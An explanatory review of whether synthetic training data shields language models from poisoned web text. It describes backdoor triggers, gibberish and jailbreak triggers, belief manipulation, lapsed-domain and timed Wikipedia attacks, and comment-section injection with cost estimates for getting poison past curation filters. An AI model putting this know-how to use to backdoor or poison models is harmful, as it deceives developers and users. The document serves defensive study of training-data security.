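# Does synthetic training data protect language models from poisoned web content?

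## What are data poisoning and synthetic training data?

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this risk because their developers take most of the training text from the public web. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or fill a website with text of their choice, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024).

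Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. Developers now use it in almost every stage of building a language model, according to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Because the text comes from a model rather than from strangers on the web, it might contain less planted material than scraped pages do. How much less depends on how the text was produced, especially on what the model that wrote it (the generating model) was given as input or had already learned. The model trained on the synthetic text is the student model.

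### From web page to trained model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model works through a corpus of up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training maximises as

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

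where uᵢ is a token of the corpus, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or for who wrote it. A planted sentence counts as much as an honest one of the same length.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training on example questions and answers. Later methods reward preferred answers, as judged by people, by a stronger model or, in mathematics and programming, by a program that checks the result. Zhang and colleagues regard pretraining as the more practical target for an outside attacker, because companies often check their post-training data by hand and nobody can check a whole pretraining corpus.

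Much of that corpus comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new snapshot of the web nearly every month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses, or about a third, had not appeared in any earlier crawl, so no check of the older archives could have covered those pages.

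Curation turns raw web pages into training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, follow the steps behind Dolma 3, an open corpus that draws 97% of its available documents from Common Crawl. An extraction program first strips menus and other page elements outside the main text, leaving plain text. Simple rules then remove pages that come from blocked addresses or are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps documents that a classifier rates as more than 0.65 likely to be English, and a quality classifier keeps those that score above a threshold set for their topic. Deduplication removes repeated documents.

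These filters evaluate whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text. They will therefore tend to keep or remove a false comment along with the well-written article it appears under.

### What attackers try to achieve

Graf and colleagues distinguish two broad purposes of data poisoning. An attacker may want to reach the model's users by making it repeat a claim or recommendation, or may want to damage the model itself. Experiments test more specific versions of these aims.

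A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. Backdoors are hard to discover because the model behaves normally without the trigger, which a tester is unlikely to type by chance. Developers sometimes plant backdoors in their own models for research. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, the model's developers added a very small number of poisoned examples with benign effects to their pretraining corpus to test whether the behaviour would last through post-training.

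Denial-of-service poisoning makes a model answer with gibberish, usually after a trigger. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built, the poisoned documents look like chats in which a user's message contains the trigger and the reply is a run of random characters. They also suggest a fairly innocent use. A publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot that looks the pages up produces nonsense and not a free summary of them. To decide what counts as gibberish they use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a second model finds a text:

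PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 100, roughly equivalent to an average token probability below 1%.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The experiments use dangerous requests, but a harmless example might be an assistant trained not to write pupils' homework, which would write the essay anyway if the request ended in the trigger. A related aim is context extraction, in which the trigger makes the model repeat the text it has just received, including any confidential instructions from the company that runs it.

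Belief manipulation works without a trigger. The poisoned model favours a claim or an entity whenever the subject comes up. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, it says that HP printers are better than Epson printers or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They test for this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to two opposing answers. On the printer question, the attack succeeds if the model gives a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

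Belief manipulation differs from the other aims in two ways that matter for synthetic data. It affects every user who asks about the subject, not only those who know a secret string, and the poison is ordinary prose, with no strange characters for a filter to catch.

### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data varies widely in how it relates to the web, and some of it is generated from prompts alone. In Self-Instruct, one of the techniques that van Duijn and colleagues describe, developers give a model a small set of human-written instructions and have it generate new tasks and answers over many rounds. Other pipelines ask the model to write from the perspectives of many different personas to get more variety. A simpler method is to have a strong model answer questions from public collections, real users or paid workers. In all these cases, the model is given no web pages, so its output comes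 from the prompt and its earlier training.

Rewriting stays much closer to the source. A model rephrases an existing web document, and the new version serves as training text. Graf and colleagues describe a method called WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). In their implementation, they split a page's text into paragraphs of at most 225 words, a model rewrites each paragraph separately in the kind of English found on Wikipedia, and a program joins the results into a new document. The method is meant to improve the prose, and nobody designed it as a defence against poisoning.

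Developers can also use a web passage as seed text. The generating model reads the passage and writes something new based on it, often questions with their answers. One motive is to improve the quality of the synthetic data. According to van Duijn and colleagues, freely generated text tends to lack diversity and to inherit the generating model's errors, and later methods are meant to correct this by basing generation on source documents. When those documents come from the open web, they bring outsiders' text back into the process.

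Another kind of synthetic data consists of problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes candidate solutions, a program runs the code or compares the result with a known answer, and only the solutions that pass go into the training set. The test is strict, but it checks only the result, so an exercise about the fuel consumption of two cars can pass and still contain a remark about which car is better.

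The boundaries between these procedures are not sharp, and one training item may pass through several of them. For example, a developer might rewrite a web page, use the new version as seed text for a mathematics problem, and then check the solution with a program.

### Three reasons to expect protection

The simplest reason to expect synthetic data to protect a model is that it replaces web text. Each synthetic document used in place of a scraped page gives outsiders one less opportunity to insert poisoned text. But a developer who adds synthetic text without removing any web pages keeps every poisoned page and only lowers the poisoned share of the corpus. This matters because Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor depends largely on the number of poisoned documents, not their share.

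Rewriting may also protect a model by destroying the planted wording. A backdoor requires its trigger to appear character for character in the training text, and a denial-of-service attack also requires the gibberish. A model that rewrites a paragraph as clean prose is likely to drop or repair both. Rewriting is likely to protect much less against belief manipulation, because a good paraphrase should keep the meaning.

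The last reason is that a poisoned model shows a planted behaviour when a prompt touches on the poisoned subject or contains the trigger, and the prompts that developers use to generate data seldom do either. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million prompts from public collections. For a model poisoned to praise Donald Trump, for example, they looked at how many of the prompts mention him. In the four comparisons they report, the relevant prompts made up between 0.00% and 0.24% of the collection. They add that an attacker cannot raise this share by planting more poison, because the developer of the student model chooses the prompts.

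Only 0.24% of the collection's 939,343 prompts are on the poisoned subject, but that is still about 2,250 prompts. Experiments are needed to tell whether that is enough to affect a student model.

All three reasons are only expectations at this point, and later sections test each of them against the evidence.

### One planted claim on four paths

An example shows where each reason applies. Graf and colleagues used invented claims that Citroen makes better cars than Renault, each based on a different advantage, such as comfort, safety or cost. Suppose someone posts one of these claims as a comment under a travel article, Common Crawl captures the page, and the page passes the quality filters.

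On the first path, the developer keeps the page as scraped. The student model trains on the comment word for word and gives a slightly higher probability to "Citroen" after this kind of question. If other pages contain similar comments with different arguments, the model can learn their shared preference and not just one sentence. None of the three reasons for protection applies here.

On the second path, a model rewrites the page first. This removes the original wording, so the outcome depends on whether the claim survives. The rewriting model may omit the comment, soften it to one driver's opinion or render it faithfully. Because the recipe handles paragraphs one at a time, the model may also receive the comment without the article above it, and could turn a stranger's remark into a plain statement in encyclopaedic English. The rarity of prompts about cars offers no protection on this path,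 because the planted text is part of the input.

The third path uses the page as seed text. The generating model may produce questions only about the journey and leave out the comment, which removes the claim. It may also generate a question about which brand is more comfortable, with "Citroen" as the answer. The student model would then train on the claim as a question and a confident answer, in a form close to what users later ask. One passage can produce several such pairs.

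In the fourth, longer path, a first model trains on the scraped page and acquires the preference. Its developer, or another company, later uses it to write training data for a student model. The student never trains on the comment itself, and the original page may no longer exist. Filtering web pages at this stage would not help, because the preference is now in the generating model's parameters. The third reason matters most here, because the student's training data states the claim only if some prompt leads the generating model to compare cars.

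### Model collapse and manipulated search answers

Data poisoning is easy to confuse with model collapse, a gradual decay that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. Unlike poisoning, model collapse involves no attacker. Rare facts and unusual phrases appear less often in each round, so the next model learns them less well and the text grows repetitive. Van Duijn and colleagues give the standard remedy, which is to keep human writing in the corpus. This makes it harder to replace web text for security, because much of that human writing comes from the open web.

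The other problem, which researchers confusingly also call poisoning, is false pages that a chatbot reads while it is answering. Many assistants first search the web or a document store and then write their answer from what they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Attackers can write documents for these assistants to find. *CamoDocs* (2026) presents an attack of this type that uses camouflaged documents. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) deals with passages written to produce a chosen answer to a chosen question. It also addresses an obstacle to such attacks, which is that many systems split documents into pieces and rerank the pieces before the model reads them.

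An attack through search results doesn't change the model's parameters, so the false answer should disappear once the false page is gone from the results. Poison from training remains after the page is gone, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing it from a pretrained model may require retraining from scratch. The same page can do both kinds of damage if it appears in a search and is later crawled for training data. A false answer from a chatbot with web access is weak evidence that anyone has poisoned its training data, because the answer may have come from a search result.

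## How much training text is synthetic, and how much of it still comes from the web?

Published training recipes range from about 1% to about 30% synthetic text, and one may reach 40%. Even the recipes with the most synthetic text depend heavily on the web, because developers keep scraped pages in the corpus and generate much of the synthetic text from them.

### Corpora that consist mainly of scraped text

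According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3 and every document in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. The web's share of Dolma 3 is smaller in tokens than in documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on Dolma 3, lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl. Scientific PDFs account for much of the difference. They make up about 1% of the available documents, but the average PDF is more than ten times as long as the average web page, and PDFs supply 13.6% of the training tokens. Code from GitHub supplies 6.9% and Wikipedia 0.04%.

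Outsiders can also add text to most of these other sources. The institute collected the PDFs with its own crawler, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. Anyone can publish code on GitHub. The developers describe the whole pretraining mix as natural data, meaning they didn't have a model write it. But some pages probably contain chatbot text, since the crawls run to the end of 2024 and website owners were using chatbots by then.

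Synthetic text enters Olmo 3 mainly in midtraining, a short stage after pretraining that uses a smaller, more selective corpus. Of the 100 billion tokens in the midtraining mix, 57.5 billion come from datasets labelled as synthetic and 27.4 billion from scraped web pages. Synthetic text makes up just under 1% of pretraining and midtraining data combined. Its influence may be larger than that figure suggests, because it comes late and the developers chose it to improve particular skills.

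More than half of the synthetic tokens in the midtraining mix began as text from a public website, as this breakdown of the datasets in *Olmo 3* shows:

| Starting material | What the generating model wrote | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages about mathematics | Rewritten pages | 7.4 |
| General web pages | Questions and answers | 5.0 |
| Reddit posts and comments | Multiple-choice questions | 5.9 |
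| Wikipedia passages | Reading-comprehension questions | 3.0 |
| Python files from GitHub | Rewritten code | 10.0 |
| Other material, such as problem sets and instruction collections | Problems, solutions, answers and reasoning | 26.3 |

The last row may also contain some web text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar plan for the institute's previous model, which was pretrained mostly on web data and then trained on filtered web pages and specialised collections, many of them synthetic.

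### Rewriting on the scale of trillions of tokens

Nvidia made rewriting a much larger part of its corpora. Its Nemotron-CC, released in December 2024, originally contained 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, according to *KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean and English model. A fairly small model, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, wrote the synthetic text from the corpus's high-quality pages.

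KORMo's developers took 1 trillion of those synthetic tokens but only 280 billion of the scraped ones. They also used other scraped corpora, including 1 trillion tokens from DCLM. Of the 3.46 trillion tokens in their pretraining corpus, at least 30% are synthetic and at least 62% are raw web text.

Nvidia has since extended rewriting to pages with lower quality scores. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists synthetic versions for only the highest of three quality grades. For the next model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used five prompts to rewrite pages of the second-highest grade from 110 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and 2025. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. The mixture in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also includes synthetic versions of medium-quality pages.

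Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens. Scraped and rewritten web pages together make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 46% of the whole run. That is a minimum for the web's contribution, because the mixture has separate categories for Wikipedia, code, PDFs and a collection that includes Reddit.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, count the production of synthetic text for another model, Trinity Large, among the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion are rephrased web documents, about 1 trillion come from similar work in other languages, and about 800 billion are code that a model produced by rephrasing or improving selected files. Nearly all of the synthetic text therefore began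 as an existing document. The company prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens, from which the developers sampled 17 trillion for training. Sirovatka and colleagues don't state how much of the synthetic text went into that mix, but if all of it did, it would make up about 40%.

Developers also use one another's synthetic data. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens come from Nvidia's public releases. These releases include both scraped and synthetic text, so not all of the 70% is synthetic. A mistake in how Nvidia selected pages, or in the models it used for rewriting, could therefore affect a model that Nvidia did not help train.

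None of these figures can be assumed to hold for closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OLMo* (2024) noted that developers often withhold pretraining data even when they release a model's parameters, and they share still less about closed models. A closed laboratory may use far more or far less synthetic text than Nvidia does, and it may also use private or licensed text that appears in none of the open corpora. Without token counts, outsiders cannot reliably estimate the synthetic share.

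### Adding synthetic text and replacing web text

Synthetic text keeps scraped pages away from the student model only where it replaces them, and the documented recipes mostly add it beside them.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists scraped web pages in three quality grades in its training mixture. For the top two grades, it also lists synthetic text that a model generated from filtered web documents. Nvidia used five prompts on the middle grade, so one page could supply its original text and up to five synthetic versions. Nvidia generated the synthetic text to get more unique high-quality tokens, and it still trained on the scraped pages.

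Synthetic text still displaces some scraped text, because a training run has a fixed length. When a developer includes 2 trillion synthetic tokens in a run of 25 trillion, 23 trillion are left for everything else. But the web remains a source, and developers may cut repeated passes over the same pages before they drop any page entirely.

Olmo 3 comes closer to replacing web text with synthetic text, but only during midtraining, where synthetic tokens outnumber scraped web tokens by about two to one. By then the model has already trained on 4.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The developers also kept web pages and PDFs in the midtraining mix to avoid too sharp a change from the pretraining data.

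*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares scraped and synthetic text directly. Before midtraining Steerling-8B, its developers trained three versions, each on 10 billion tokens of natural-language text plus the same mathematics data. The first used scraped pages, the second used questions and answers that a model had written from the same collection of pages, and the third used a mixture. Their average benchmark scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The developers chose the scraped pages, which did slightly better on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

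These results suggest that developers can replace web text without losing much performance, at least in a short run late in training. But they have little reason to do so unless they care about something other than benchmark scores, such as security. The Olmo 3 team also had mixed results with rewritten text. It tested the five synthetic parts of Nemotron-CC and found only the question-and-answer part useful enough to keep. The other four did worse than natural data.

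*It's All Training* (2026) is subtitled "A Fully Synthetic Single-Stage Recipe for LLMs". A fully synthetic corpus contains no page exactly as its owner published it, but its text may still derive from the web. If a model rewrote every page in Common Crawl, the result would be fully synthetic, but every document would still depend on what somebody had posted.

### Where outsiders' text enters synthetic data

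Web text enters synthetic data most directly when a model rewrites a web page. How much of the page remains depends on the instructions. At one extreme, Nvidia used phi-4, a Microsoft model from December 2024, to remove menus and other clutter from web pages that contain computer code. The model had to leave the code, which was the part that mattered for training, unchanged. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a corpus of 428 billion tokens from this process.

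Translation also carries a page's content into a new document, so a claim on an English web page could reach a language in which nobody had posted it. For a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super with better support for Indian languages, Nvidia had a model translate full English documents, mainly from Nemotron-CC, into twelve languages. Automatic checks assessed the translations, but people reviewed only a sample. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) allocates 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run to these translations and natural text in the same languages.

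Seed text gives outsiders a less predictable influence. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, distinguishes between data that starts from a seed corpus and data that starts from a topic. Only the seed-based kind needs a passage as input, and that passage can play very different roles, as three of Nvidia's datasets show.

Nvidia made a science dataset of 4.3 million question-and-answer examples, about 31.7 billion tokens. For each one, a model read part of a web document and wrote a graduate-level question that a reader could answer without the document. The model then answered the question without seeing the passage, so the answer came from what the model already knew, and the page influenced it only through the question's wording and subject.

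Nvidia used the same collection of documents for shorter questions, but each of those training examples is a passage copied from a document, followed by questions and answers about it. A planted sentence in that passage reaches the student model word for word, even if the generating model doesn't repeat it. A dataset built this way can be labeled "synthetic" even though part of its text is copied. Nvidia took the method from Nemotron-CC, the source of the 5 billion tokens of web-based questions and answers in Olmo 3's midtraining mix.

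For the last dataset, Nvidia extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and gave each one, with its context, to a model, which wrote a question with a short answer or several options. Here the facts that the student model should learn come from the articles. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding these questions to the final 100 billion tokens of training raised a smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40.24% to 50.16%. Nvidia didn't test false statements, but a method that teaches true facts this well could probably also teach a false one that an editor had inserted into an article.

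Some pipelines search for specific source text instead of using each page in turn. To write science questions for post-training, Nvidia selected graduate-level articles from its pretraining corpus, put them in a searchable database and retrieved thousands of passages that matched its queries. A model then wrote questions from these passages, and other models checked later variants of the questions for correct format, unchanged intent and consistent reasoning. An outsider's text would have to match one of the queries to be used, so it is less likely to be used here than in general rewriting. But a well-formed question with a false premise could still pass the checks.

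Training data made from records of agents at work can also contain outside text. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in steps, and the record of those steps can include whatever it read along the way. For Nemotron 3 Nano, agents read problems that people had reported on GitHub, explored the code and tried to fix the fault. If an agent browsed the web, its record would include text from each page it opened, and anyone with a website could have written some of that text.

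*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an even larger project, with 1.17 trillion tokens of mid- and post-training data. The main source the developers assembled themselves is a collection of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. Four pipelines turn them into coding data for agents, and 1.3 million office files from the same projects serve as material for other tasks. The developers list "no verification in many pipelines" among the principles behind their data. Skipping verification leaves fewer chances to notice a planted instruction or claim.

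Models can generate agent data without being given any web pages. For conversations in which an assistant uses tools, Nvidia had models play the user, the assistant and the tools, and another model discarded inconsistent results. A set of legal questions in Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus was also made without web pages. A program assembled the questions from templates, invented people and fixed lists of states and legal claims, and a model then rephrased some of them.

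Strangers can write the prompts in a training set even if they wrote none of its documents. To make training data for general conversation, Nvidia generated answers to messages from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Someone who used one of those chatbots during data collection may have unknowingly written part of a later model's training set.

In all these cases, including the ones that use no outside documents, web content can still affect the synthetic text indirectly, through the generating model's own pretraining. Much of the synthetic text in these corpora comes from a few families of models. Nvidia used Qwen3 models to rewrite pages, and the Olmo 3 team used them to rewrite mathematics pages. Nvidia also used Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to generate its collection of question-and-answer data for pretraining, which *EngGPT2* (2026) lists among its sources.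 For other parts of the midtraining mix, the Olmo 3 team used closed OpenAI models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. Outsiders cannot inspect the training corpora of those OpenAI models, so the origin of the generated text is partly unknown even though Olmo 3's own data is public.

When Nvidia audited its synthetic post-training data, it found that some of the generating models had produced reasoning and answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed examples that matched certain keywords and patterns, such as "our values", though a filter for set phrases would probably miss the same opinion in different words. The audit shows that synthetic data can contain opinions that the student model's developer never asked for. It is not evidence of data poisoning, since the generating models could have learned such language from ordinary text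 or from their own developers.

Quality classifiers also influence which text enters the training data. Developers use them to select pages for rewriting and sometimes to select the synthetic text itself. The classifier for Dolma 3 learned from examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples included WildChat conversations and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, and the ordinary ones came from a web corpus. Because these examples came from public text, an outsider could try to influence the classifier by writing some of them, but would probably need to write a large number to change it noticeably.

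A classifier can also make mistakes without any interference. After Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English, its classifiers gave high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations. Nvidia discovered the problem only after it had started training Nemotron 3 Nano. It then used a language model to filter the translated dataset again before release, removing about 10.6% of the tokens.

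## Can an outsider still get poisoned text into a web training corpus?

An outsider can probably still get poisoned text into a web training corpus. The best public estimate, which comes from a simulation, is that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen web page has about a 1 in 750 chance of getting it into a finished training corpus. For the real campaigns journalists have reported so far, the evidence shows an effect only on answers that chatbots draw from live search.

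### Lapsed domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how an attacker could gain that ability, and described two methods that would have worked on datasets in use at the time.

One method exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. A collection of captioned images can have billions of entries, and its maintainers often publish only the captions and image addresses because of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images again. If a domain's registration lapses, somebody else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and later users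 see different content at the same address.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% in the largest collection to at least 0.61% in FaceScrub, an older set of face photographs. Even new datasets were exposed. The developers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect its images, so on the day it came out in August 2022, lapsed domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of them.

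To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and training an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

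Split-view poisoning is less of a threat to text corpora built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl stores the pages it collects, so someone who later buys a domain cannot alter its archived pages. But the buyer can still put text on the domain for the next crawl to collect.

The other method targets Wikipedia, whose text developers usually take from official snapshots, not from the live site. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is present when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when the process would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They call an attack timed this way frontrunning.

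Carlini and colleagues estimated the chance that a timed edit to a Wikipedia article would arrive in time and still be there when the snapshot process reached the page. They combined their predictions of when that would happen with 18 months of records on how long bad edits had lasted before someone reversed them, and made no edits themselves. The chance averaged 6.5% across articles in the English edition. Among 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and the rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers don't expect anyone to achieve such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits how quickly people can edit and blocks abusive accounts and addresses.

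### Defences since 2023

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A downloader can then discard any image whose fingerprint no longer matches. The maintainers of six datasets have adopted the proposal. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

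Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless material, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, they proposed making the snapshots less predictable or checking them before release. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed or randomly timed malicious edit, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted moderators made in that time. This would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site,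 acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

Wikipedia's share of training data has also fallen. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. That share understates Wikipedia's influence because developers also generate synthetic data from its articles. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions generated from Wikipedia passages, more than the roughly 2.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia in its pretraining mix. In this case, synthetic data may carry a successful poisoned edit into more of the training data.

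Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl. The web has no trusted earlier version and no moderator who reviews changes, and a legitimate page may change completely between two crawls. They suggested that developers might accept an item only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to plant it many times. An attacker could do that through comment sections.

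### From a comment section to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for comments, meaning the chance that an attempt to plant text on a web page puts that text into the final corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The added text is captured if it survives after a crawler saves the page and an extraction program converts the page to plain text. The last term is the chance that the page then passes the filters. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to pages that passed the steps before it.

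To estimate the first term, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment systems, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments in saved copies of such pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. After they ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the text. Finally, they put the pages through Dolma 3's filters. This is what would happen to a million randomly chosen pages at the rates they measured:

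| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%. A separate check for duplicate documents made no difference.

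The planted text had very little effect on the filters. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all three, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and the difference was not significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. These results are expected when filters score whole pages, since most of the score depends on text that the attacker didn't write.

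None of the filters checks whether a claim is true. A page containing a test comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

### How much could comments contribute?

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% of Dolma 3's documents that planted comments could affect with Wikipedia's share, which is about half as large at 0.067%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could poison 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. If that rate held for Dolma 3's Wikipedia documents, the edits would poison only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3.

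The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after curation. Since curation removes many pages, poisoned pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. But the 0.13% assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl. In a crawl the size of the one from August 2026, with 2.14 billion pages, that would mean posting on about 73 million pages. The 0.13% is therefore an upper limit on what comments could contribute.

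A more realistic attacker would want to get a fixed number of poisoned documents into the corpus. The number of pages needed is that target divided by the probability that a page is included. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Getting that many into the corpus would take about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower inclusion probability and put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages.

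The figure of 190,000 overstates the attack's difficulty because it includes attempts on pages without comments. An attacker can see whether a page has a comment section and skip the 96.6% of pages without one. On the remaining pages, a planted comment has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus, so 250 poisoned documents would take about 6,300 successfully posted comments. Spammers already post comments automatically, so having to post that many is unlikely on its own to stop a determined group.

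### Why advertisements don't reach the corpus

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't get poisoned text into a training corpus, because the text that a crawler collects doesn't include the words of the advert. This is true even though anyone with a budget can use an automated advertising network to place an advert on thousands of websites whose owners never approved it individually.

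Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts. Advertising slots are usually still empty at that point, because a script fills them later in the visitor's browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert.

Some other crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of the advertising units were separate documents embedded in the page, and the browser keeps their contents apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself. All the text the researchers inspected was either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray program code, not text written by advertisers.

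These results apply only to adverts from automated networks. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves and publishes as part of the page. A sponsored article is ordinary page text, so a crawler can collect it, but a buyer would have to deal with each publisher separately.

### How reliable is the comment estimate?

The first step is the weakest because Graf and colleagues looked for comment systems in saved pages, and a page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a larger scan of the same crawl, they found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 of them (about 23%) had forms that allow posting without an account. If the other rates stay the same, counting only those pages lowers the inclusion probability from 0.13% to about 0.03%. An attacker choosing pages at random would then need about 820,000 attempts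 to get 250 documents included. Creating accounts would let the attacker post on some of the other pages, but it would take more work.

Spam protection would lower the number further. The researchers posted comments only on websites hosted on their own machines, because posting on real sites could have harmed users. So they could not measure how many comments a spam filter would block or a moderator would delete. If these defences stopped nine comments out of ten, an attacker would have to submit about 63,000 comments, instead of 6,300, to get 250 documents into the corpus. The true blocking rate could be higher or lower, and probably varies a lot between a well-run newspaper and an abandoned blog.

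The comment also has to be online when the crawler visits. In the simulation, the planted text was already on the saved page. On the real web, a comment might appear after the last crawl of that page, or a moderator might remove it before the next one. A patient attacker who misses one crawl can wait for the next.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low for a careful attacker. The rates are averages over all pages, including many that would fail the filters whatever their comments contained. Dolma 3's developers have published their filtering tools, so an attacker could target pages likely to pass. Graf and colleagues note that this openness could put models with public data at a disadvantage, but they didn't measure how much an attacker would gain. They also warn that planted text could more easily make up a large share of the available material in languages with little text online.

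The result may also differ for other corpora, because the researchers tested only one set of filters. Looser quality standards would let through more planted comments, but removing the quality filter entirely would raise the estimate only to about 0.28%. Looser standards matter for synthetic data because Nvidia now rewrites pages from lower quality grades as well as the best ones, so the rewriting model reads any comments planted on those pages. AI companies' own crawlers may also visit different pages than Common Crawl does, or visit them more often.

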